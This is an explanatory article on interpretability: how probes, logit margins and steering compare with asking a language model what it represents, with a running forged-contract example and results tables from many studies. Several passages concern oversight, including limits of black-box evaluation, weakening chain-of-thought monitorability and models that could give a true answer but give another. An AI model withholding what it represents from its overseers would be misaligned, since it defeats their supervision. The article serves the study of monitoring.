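# How much of what a language model represents can be reached by asking it

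## What it means to reach a representation by asking

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what text comes next. Between reading and writing, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, which can carry information that the written text leaves out. A model might compute numbers that differ reliably between forged and genuine contracts, yet summarise a forged contract without mentioning the forgery. Asking means putting a question to the model in text and reading the text it returns. Researchers have only partly established how much of the information in those numbers can be reached by asking.

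People supervise language models largely by asking them questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators can often only query a model and read its outputs. This kind of supervision will miss anything the model represents that no answer reveals.

Suppose a bank gives a model a forged loan contract. A careful reader could detect the forgery because the notary signed the contract in 2019 but, according to page four, was not licensed until 2021. Has the model registered that the contract is forged?

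### Inside the model

The model splits the contract into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions, and then the feed-forward step works on each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A contract of 2,000 tokens would therefore produce 64,000 activations in that model, or about 262 million numbers, while a YES or NO answer about the contract carries one bit.

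After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a fixed matrix and gets a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities this formula gives, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The logit margin is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, such as YES and NO. A margin of 2 in favor of YES makes it about 7.4 times as likely as NO.

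A decoding rule then selects the next token, either by taking the most likely one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). That token is added to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one.

Because a language model reads its own output, it can work through a problem in writing. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and an overseer who can see it has more to read than the answer alone. Models can also reason without writing the steps down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes this ability partly to better next-token prediction and some changes in architecture, and expects written reasoning to reveal less about a model's thinking as models grow more capable.

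### From text to activations

An investigator at the bank has seven ways to find out about the forgery. Four require no access to the model's internals. The other three (token probabilities, a probe and steering) require progressively deeper access.

| Method | What the investigator does | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Asks "Is anything wrong with this contract?" | Text |
| Forced choice | Asks "Is this contract forged? YES or NO" | Text |
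| Many samples | Asks 1,000 times and counts the replies that mention forgery | Text |
| Token probabilities | Reads the margin between the YES and NO logits | Logits |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on activations from known forgeries and genuine contracts, then applies it to this one | Reading activations |
| Steering | Changes the activations while the model runs and watches the reply | Writing activations |
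| Observed behaviour | Asks nothing, and sees whether the model approves the loan | Text and actions |

Charnock and colleagues call access to text alone "black-box" access. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. "White-box" access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

A forced choice can give a different result from a free answer. The vocabulary holds several tokens for the same word ("Yes", "yes", "YES"), and an investigator who compares the logits of only one "yes" token and one "no" token may pick two that the model would never have written. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) proves that such a comparison need not agree with the written answer. Free answers have problems too. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested models of different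 sizes on logical conclusions and found that, when answering freely, a model with 8 billion parameters did worse than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. Under forced choice, larger models never did worse than smaller ones.

Repeated sampling reveals answers that a model gives only occasionally, but it has limits. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

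Token probabilities show how strongly the model leaned toward its answer, which the answer alone does not show. Suppose the investigator asks "Is this contract forged?" about three forged contracts and three genuine ones. The margins of YES over NO are 5.1, 4.4 and 3.2 for the forged contracts, and 3.9, 2.8 and 2.5 for the genuine ones. Every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES six times and is right three times, no better than chance. But the forged contract has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of one forged and one genuine contract. (The exception is 3.2 against 3.9.) That fraction, 0.89, is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 3 would classify five of the six contracts correctly, but the AUC would stay the same because it does not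 depend on the cut-off.

Villuri and colleagues gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single edit. The model answered YES to every one, but its logit margin separated the valid from the invalid with an AUC of 0.89, and probes on its activations scored 0.96. Anyone who read only the answers would have concluded that the model could not tell them apart.

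A probe reads a model's internal activations rather than its logits. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in an activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. If a probe separates forged contracts from genuine ones that were not in its training data, the forgery is decodable from the activations. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, and a probe can also succeed for uninteresting reasons, so probing studies need controls.

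In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives at several of these levels. They showed three vision-language models pictures of coloured solids, asked whether a certain object was there, and requested a one-word reply. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture. In one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the activations identified the object's colour with an accuracy of 0.85, against 0.12 for guessing among the eight colours. A probe on only the top two logits, in practice those for yes and no, reached 0.14, while one on a few dozen of the highest logits (twice the number of layers) reached 0.85 again. With only 20 logits, the number available through many commercial interfaces, the best accuracy was 0.48. Less information survived about the rest of the picture. Estimates of how many other objects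 it contained were off by an average of 0.60 from the activations, 1.27 from the few dozen logits and 1.78 from the top two, against 2.00 for guessing. A good deal of what people call internal information therefore reaches the logits, at least when it concerns the object asked about, and is lost only when the model chooses a word.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The investigator finds a direction v that goes with a concept, for instance the average difference between activations on forged and on genuine contracts, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

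h ← h + αv

A negative α weakens the concept, and the investigator can also remove the direction entirely. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite a well-known case in which researchers strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model's output turned to the bridge. They distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate. A probe can support the claim that information has formed in the activations, but showing that the model uses that information takes an intervention. If adding the "forged" direction makes the model call a genuine contract forged, this shows that the direction can change the answer, but it is little evidence of whether the model had registered the real forgery. The better test is to remove the direction while the model handles the forged contract and see whether its behavior changes.

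Observing a model's behaviour requires no more access than asking it a question. If the model rejects loan applications with forged contracts but approves otherwise identical ones with genuine contracts, something in it distinguishes the two, regardless of what it says when asked.

### What a question changes

A question to a language model becomes part of the text the model is processing, and how much it affects the processing of the rest depends on where it is placed. In most language models, each position can draw only on earlier positions, so later tokens can read earlier states but cannot update them (Ok and Lee, 2026, *Lost in the Prompt Order*). A question placed after a contract therefore adds new activations without changing the contract's own, while a question placed before it can change how the model processes every line.

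Ok and Lee showed how much the order of a prompt can affect accuracy. They gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage, placing the passage either before or after the question and answer options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. Removing the passage from the second version made little difference, because the models had processed the options before seeing any evidence. When the researchers repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose by 8.2 points. Copying in the options' activations from the passage-first version recovered 6.0 points, which ties the loss to those activations and not to the wording.

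In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic gave a model the same passage after two different questions. They asked it either to predict the next word, which might require a past-tense verb, or to say when the events took place. They then examined the passage's activations with the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The word "past" appeared only under the question about time. The model's next-word predictions also had the right tense, so it was using the passage's tense under both questions, and the question determined whether the word for that tense was ready to be said.

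This makes an honest YES from the bank's model harder to interpret. Suppose the model summarised the contract without comment and then, when asked, called it a forgery. It may have registered the forgery while writing the summary, or it may equally have compared the two dates for the first time when asked. The investigator cannot tell which from the answer alone, and needs the activations from the summary or some sign in the model's behaviour at the time.

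"The model did not say it" can therefore describe three different findings. The weakest is that the output omitted the information, as when the summary left out the forgery. A model's output normally omits nearly everything in its activations, so the omission is not a sign of concealment or incapacity.

Information is *not said unless asked* when the model's summary omits the forgery but the model reports it when asked directly. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) uses the term "verbalizable information" for what a model does not output but could if asked. An overseer can get this information if someone thinks to ask for it.

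*Not sayable under any question* is a far stronger claim, and no experiment can fully establish it, because nobody can try every question. Gekhman and colleagues came closer than most when they found that, for 9% of their questions, a probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But they used only one wording of each question. The model might have given some of those answers in a multiple-choice version, so the result is strong evidence about free recall but weaker evidence about asking in general.

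"Sayable" must also mean more than that the model could produce the words, because sampling gives every token some probability, so a model can in principle say anything. The model that answered YES 1,200 times was right 600 times. An answer conveys the information only if the model gives it more often when it is true than when it is false. A model may also be able to give the true answer yet give another, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

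### A share of what?

Suppose the bank tests 100 forged contracts. A probe flags 90 of them. When asked, the model calls 45 of those 90 forged, and none of the other ten. Asking has then reached half of what the probe reached, or 45% of all the forgeries. But if each forgery rests on ten false details and the model can name only one of them, asking has reached at most a tenth of the details. These figures are all correct, but they count different things, and none of them is the share of everything the model represents.

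Lee and colleagues argue that even the claim that a model represents something has a definite meaning only for a stated model, place inside it, feature and dataset. They describe a model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the same boards were labelled as "my disc" against "your disc" instead, the probes reached 99%.

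Gekhman and colleagues count by *facts*. For each question, they took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and measured how often the correct one scored higher. They did this with scores from the model's token probabilities and again with scores from a probe, and defined hidden knowledge as the amount by which the probe's result exceeded the other. On average, the probe's result was 40% higher in relative terms. The 9% above comes from the same experiment, but it is the share of questions on which the probe perfectly ranked an answer that sampling never produced, while the 40% compares average rankings.

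Counting by *test items* is simpler, but the result depends heavily on which items are included. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used 80 questions about cause and effect, chosen because the text contradicts common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, probes of the activations recovered the answer that the text supports at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers matched it 35% to 52.5% of the time. Because the items were chosen for this conflict, the results show that models' answers can be much less accurate than probes, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

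*Activation variance* measures how much of the numerical variation in the activations a given part accounts for. The Anthropic researchers found that the J-space, the part built from a few of the Jacobian lens's word directions at a time, accounts for a median of 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector. Variance measures size, and a direction that accounts for a thousandth of it could still determine the model's output, so this result doesn't mean that models can report 6% of what they know.

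One could instead count *features*, the separate directions into which researchers break down activations. The same researchers found most of these outside the J-space, but how many features a model has depends on the tool used to find them. Counting *concepts* is also difficult, because the basic Jacobian lens covers only those that a single token can name. For the bank's contract, it could list "fake" or "fraud" but not "the notary signed before getting a licence".

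## How researchers establish that information is represented

To claim that the bank's model registered the forgery, the investigator needs evidence from its activations, and most such evidence comes from linear probes. The commonest kind, a logistic probe, takes the activation h at one layer and position and computes a probability:

p(forged | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b moves the threshold. Training finds the w and b that minimise

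Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i (w·h_i + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where y_i is +1 for a forged contract and −1 for a genuine one. The first term shrinks as the probe puts contracts further on the correct side of the threshold. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training examples. The language model itself stays as it was.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used such probes to test whether models represent three properties of a user's request: whether it requires outside information, whether it requires some processing, and whether it requires an action that changes something. They recorded the activation at the last token of each of 1,600 labelled requests, before the model wrote anything, and trained a probe for each property at every layer. They chose the best layers on 160 other requests and scored the chosen probes on 920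 more. Choosing layers on the test requests would have inflated the scores, because the layer that scores best out of 32 does so partly by chance. Across four models, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests.

### Why a high score is not enough

A model computes its activations from its input, so they hold no information about the contract that isn't in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) makes the same point about training a probe, where the labels select a way of reading the activations but add no information to them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input. All the evidence of forgery is in the text, so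 if the activations preserve the text, such a probe could compare the two dates itself and score well even if the model never compared them.

Using a linear probe reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden coordinates through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, even though the network had never been trained. Two smooth coordinates are much easier to recover than a conflict between dates on different pages, but language models are also much wider than 100 units.

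Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a definition of information that depends on the reader. Under Shannon's classical definition, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader with limited computation may get nothing from it. Their definition therefore starts from a set V of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes, and asks how well the best of them predicts a property Y from data X:

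H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability the decoder assigns to the true value, and ∅ means the decoder receives no data. The second line is the V-information, which is how many fewer bits the best permitted decoder needs to encode Y when it receives X.

Suppose half the bank's contracts are forged. A decoder that sees no input can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for an average log loss of 1 bit per contract. If the best linear probe on layer 20 gives the true label a probability of 0.9 every time, the loss falls to 0.15 bits, so the layer holds 0.85 bits of linearly usable information. A linear classifier on the contract's word counts might stay at 50% and extract zero bits. Processing can never increase Shannon information, but it can increase V-information, which is how a model can add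 usable information to a text that already contained all the evidence.

The claim "The forgery is present at layer 20" is therefore incomplete unless the decoder is specified. The definition also applies to a model's answers. When the model answered YES to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' logical conclusions, its answers gave a reader zero bits of information, but a linear probe could extract a good deal from its activations.

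### Testing what the probe contributes

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to label each word as one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

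| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have memorised most of what it got right. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

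Random labels are an imperfect control because each word always gets the same label, and activations encode which word the model is reading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, even though other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that such a control cannot label "love" as a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, so it rewards pure memorisation and is little like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that must be large or train on a lot of data to reach its accuracy.

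Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcuts they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run will help a model recover the answer. Early activations help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position leaves only that cue. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

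A simpler control trains the same probe on the embedding layer, which represents each token without its context. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) probed for how strongly an audiobook reader stressed each word, on a three-level scale. A linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B reached 66.7% at the best layer and 62.9% on the embeddings, so only 3.8 points came from the model's processing of context. With a recurrent network as the probe, the best frozen activations from that model gave 67.8% and random word vectors gave 66.6%, so the probe could reach nearly all of that score without the model's representations.

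Researchers also check whether classifiers that don't use the model can match the probes. Choo and colleagues trained classifiers on word counts, on short character sequences and on the output of a separate text encoder, E5. They tested these classifiers and the model probes on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report called "Current Stock" but supplies the stock figure itself. The probes beat the best of the other classifiers by 19.6 to 23.6 points.

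In other studies, such baselines have removed most of a probe's apparent advantage. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for whether a question falls after a training cutoff scored 98.2%, but text features alone reached 94.0–95.2%, mainly because of the year in the question. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a probe that predicts when models will fall for shortcuts in physics problems. Its AUC was 0.11 higher than that of a word-based classifier, but only 0.033 higher than that of a fitted measure of the model's output uncertainty. The second difference is well within the margin of error, so an investigator with access to token probabilities would have learned about as much without the probe.

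Test examples should also differ from the training examples in more than wording. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, gives the example of a probe meant to locate the target object. If the target in every training scene was a red mug, the probe may have learned only to find the mug. Choo and colleagues guarded against this by never splitting related requests between the training and test sets, and by reserving five of their 25 subject areas for testing.

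### Decodable and used

Even a probe that passes all these controls does not show that the model uses the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to the same problem in neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

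In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and checking whether the model's performance got worse. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the final activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They then removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

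| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases in BERT, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered prediction accuracy. However, removing part of speech took out 585 directions, and removing that many at random accounted for 38 of the 82 points of accuracy lost. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing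 information about the starts of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

A property can also be easy to decode while explaining almost none of the variance in the activation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used an "encoding probe", which predicts the activation from a set of properties, whereas the usual probe predicts a property from the activation. The encoding probe's error is the variance it leaves unexplained, 1 − R². To measure a property's own contribution, they removed it from the set, refitted the probe, and calculated how much the error rose.

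In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but encoding probes, which predict activations from such properties, showed that the sounds contributed more to the activations. After researchers tuned the model to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode sounds from the top layers well above the baseline, although sounds now accounted for a negligible share of the variance. These shares depend partly on how researchers describe a property. When they cut the description of word meaning from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution fell to 57% of its earlier value. Encoding probes also can't show whether the model uses a property, because they measure only how prominent it is in the activations.

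### When a probe finds nothing

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had Gemma 4 31B choose between two routes through small networks of symbols. The model chose correctly in all 60 short networks and 48 of 60 longer ones. Sion then probed the model's activations for a state on the route it had not chosen. Across 293 pairs of related networks, the probe identified the right state in both networks 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% expected from random guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used text features and the model's choice.

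A model can choose well without representing the rejected route in detail, so the probe might have had nothing to find. But the probe, which compared activations with the labels' out-of-context embeddings, could not identify even labels printed in the prompt. When Sion used activations from where the model had processed each label, the score rose to 69% of pairs, but a control that identified the state on the chosen route and picked the only alternative reached 82%.

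A redesigned task blocked that shortcut. The new probe passed two checks on information it should find, scoring 89% and 76%, but scored only 52.1% on the rejected route, where guessing gives 50%. This failure is more informative than the original one because the probe worked on similar targets, but the result applies only to that probe and the activations it read.

Elazar and colleagues assumed that a model cannot use information that a probe fails to find. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) offers evidence against this. Nadaf averaged activations from worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and used the average to steer models on new words. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though applying the model's own output step to its middle layers did not reveal the answer. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten, and no decoder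 Nadaf tried worked in the other five. This shows that a direction can control behaviour without being readable as an answer. But the steering vector specifies which task to perform, so the answer may have formed only after steering.

### Comparing a probe with a question

A fair comparison between a probe and a model's answers requires the same test items for both. In *FactoryBench* (2026), researchers probed Qwen3-4B for machine faults and asked it about the same items. For questions about the type of fault, they shuffled the answer letters each time so that a preference for one letter could not be mistaken for knowledge. A linear probe detected whether a fault was present with 0.83 accuracy, while the model's answers tended to report one. Some of that gap could come from a badly placed threshold, so a fair comparison should also adjust the threshold on the model's answer probabilities,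 as training does for the probe.

A harder objection to answer is that probes get far more labelled examples than prompts do. Choo and colleagues' probes learned from 1,600 requests, while their prompts contained four examples. Some of their labels follow conventions that are hard to guess. For example, "find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user means to book. A probe can learn such a rule from its training labels, while the model has to get it from the prompt.

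Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that a probe is a measuring instrument, that the language model learns nothing from the probe's labels, and that using fewer labels would only make the measurement less precise. They regard the embedding-layer probe as the right control for what a probe learns by itself. They also tested the objection directly. Giving Qwen3.8 27B 500 example sentences raised its accuracy from 58.6% to 62.0%, still below the probe's 66.7%. Recalibrating its answer probabilities on up to 500 labelled sentences brought its accuracy to at most 62.3%, and two other ways of asking did not help.

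Another test used only words that readers stressed in some sentences and not in others, so knowing the word alone did not help predict whether it was stressed. The AUC was 0.52 for the embedding probe, 0.63 for the model's answers with 500 examples and 0.69 for the best probe. Asking the model therefore achieved about 63% of the best probe's improvement over the embedding probe.

The researchers' reply is convincing about whether the activations contain the information, but it does not explain why the model fails to report it. The labels came from recordings of particular readers, and the researchers think the model most likely reports a plausible reading of the sentence instead of the one in the recording. If so, the probe's output and the model's report describe slightly different things. Fine-tuning the model on the probe's labels would teach it the same definition the probe uses, but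 it would also change the model under study.

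## How far answers fall short of probes

Factual questions remove some of the doubt about definitions, because the same fact decides whether a probe and an answer are right. Gekhman and colleagues score a model's knowledge of a question by the share of pairs in which a correct answer beats a wrong one. With Ω as the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and a wrong answer b to question q, the share under a scoring method S is

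K(q; S) = (1/|Ω|) Σ over (a, b) in Ω of 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

The bracket is 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. K is like an AUC computed separately for each question, so a scoring method can't raise K by telling easy questions from hard ones.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", with two correct candidates ("Canberra" and "the city of Canberra") and three wrong ones (Sydney, Melbourne and Perth). Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. If the model's token probabilities rank the candidates Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, the city of Canberra, Perth, then "Canberra" ranks above all three wrong answers and "the city of Canberra" ranks above only Perth. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so K is 0.67. A probe that ranks both correct answers first orders all six pairs correctly, so its K is 1. The relative gap is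 (1 − 0.67) / 0.67, or 50%. The token probabilities still ordered two-thirds of the pairs correctly, so a 50% gap doesn't mean that half the knowledge is hidden.

### Factual knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues used two kinds of external score. The first was the probability that the model would write the answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, with or without a correction for length. For the second, they showed the model a question with a candidate answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and read the probability of the token "True". The internal score came from a linear probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct.

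The questions asked for someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or a book's author, and each had a single right answer that was hard to guess. The candidates were the model's own samples, which another language model graded. For 64% of the questions, on average, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it. To keep the probe from learning the facts, they kept every subject and answer in its training questions out of the test questions. They also trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, because a probe can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones only from activations that reflect the difference.

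The probe ranked answers better than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its result was 57% higher than the best external score for Gemma-2-9B, 48% higher for Mistral-7B and 14% higher for Llama-3-8B, or 40% higher overall. Random scores would put about half the answer pairs in the right order, so these percentages are not shares of everything the model knows. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%. The researchers suggest that training data, training methods and architecture explain the differences between models, but they did not test this.

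In every setting, the best external score was the probability of "True". This score is also why Llama's gap is small, since the probability of writing an answer did much worse there. A model can therefore often recognise a correct answer that it would rarely write, so an investigator who can supply candidate answers will get more from asking than one who can't. In one example that illustrates all three scores, the researchers asked Gemma which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine.

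| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

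The probe ranked both correct answers above the incorrect ones but gave neither a score above 0.5, so it would have rejected both if used as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. "Perfect knowledge" on this measure means only that the correct answers come first, which is a weaker finding than the phrase suggests.

The practical benefit was also modest. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, it picked a correct answer for 23.7% of questions, against 21.2% for the model's greedy answer. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the figure to 32.0%, so the samples lacked many of the correct answers that the probe would have ranked first. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked first an answer that the model never wrote. That share falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the answer a probability below 1%. The samples contained a correct answer for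 44.3% of questions, but the probe picked one for little more than half of those.

The gap Gekhman and colleagues measured between internal and external scores could be too small or too large. They call their result a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge, but that reasoning covers only the internal score. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and they tested only three. A better question might raise the external score and narrow the gap.

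Some correct answers that a model fails to give still appear in its output probabilities. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined models' next-token probabilities when the models answered wrongly or said they were unsure. The correct answer was often among the high-probability candidates. The researchers call this "submerged" knowledge and measure it with Hits@k, which checks whether the correct answer is among the k most probable candidates. By this measure, models hold significantly more factual knowledge than their accuracy shows.

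They also found that letting a model answer "unsure" can suppress correct answers. Suppose a model gives "unsure" a probability of 0.40, the right name 0.35 and a wrong name 0.25. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so the model writes "unsure". If that option were removed and the other two kept the same proportion, the right name would have a probability of 0.58 and the model would write it. People allow "unsure" to discourage false statements, but it also reduces how much of what the model represents can be reached by asking.

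A correct answer ranked near the top is weaker evidence of knowledge than one ranked first. If a question has only five plausible answers, the right one will be among the top five even if the model orders those five at random. K avoids this problem by comparing correct answers with wrong ones of the same kind.

### How much of the lead is calibration

Earlier studies mostly tested whether a probe could judge single answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found signs of error in the activations of models that were giving wrong answers. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Orgad's team also used a probe to choose the best of 30 generated answers. Gekhman and colleagues object that a probe might judge single answers by detecting the model's uncertainty, which is enough to flag an answer as doubtful without any knowledge of the right one.

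In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already asked why probes and answers disagree. They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-option questions: BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false statements). They took the option with the higher probability as the model's answer, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer as the probe.

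| Questions | Model | Answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate than the model's answers every time, but often because it was better calibrated. If probabilities are calibrated, answers given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. On BoolQ and CREAK, the probes' probabilities were close to this standard and the models' were far from it. In many of the disagreements, the model gave a high probability to the wrong answer, while the probe only slightly favoured the right one. Such cases raise the probe's accuracy without showing that the activations held a clear, correct answer.

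If models regularly represented the truth but wrote something else, the probe should be confidently right and the answer confidently wrong on many questions. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of such cases only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors and the models' answers were barely better than guessing. The researchers used one prompt template per experiment and thought a better prompt would probably change the result.

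The answers also contained information that the probes missed. In four of the six cases, a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities (last column) was more accurate than the probe alone. On SciQ with GPT-J, the probe was 4.5 points more accurate than the model's answers, and combining the two added another 1.9 points.

### Requests, speech, machines and images

The gap is different for information that is not a stored fact. The next table draws partly on three studies mentioned earlier: Choo and colleagues on what a user's request requires, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis on which words a reader stresses, and *FactoryBench* on faults in industrial robots. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) and *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested how well vision-language models report visual detail. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) asked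 a model about its own cooking.

| Information | Model | Probe | Answer | Control | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a request requires (three properties) | Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 86.0%, classifier on the text alone | Choo and colleagues |
| Stress on words, from text | Qwen3.8 27B | 66.7% | 62.0% | 62.9%, same probe on embeddings | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Stress on words, from a recording | Qwen2-Audio 7B | 74.4% | 39.2% | 48.0%, commonest label | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
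| Whether a machine has a fault | Qwen3-4B | 83% | 37% | 84%, untrained network | *FactoryBench* |
| Which of six faults it has | Qwen3-4B | 49% | 13% | 52%, untrained network | *FactoryBench* |
| Same point in two photos of a scene | DINOv2 encoder with Vicuna | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1%, answer with a blank image | Fu and colleagues |
| Exact copy of a shape | Qwen3-VL-8B | 64% | 41% | 25%, guessing | Zhang |
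| Same part on two different objects | Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 43.8% | 25%, guessing | Zhang |
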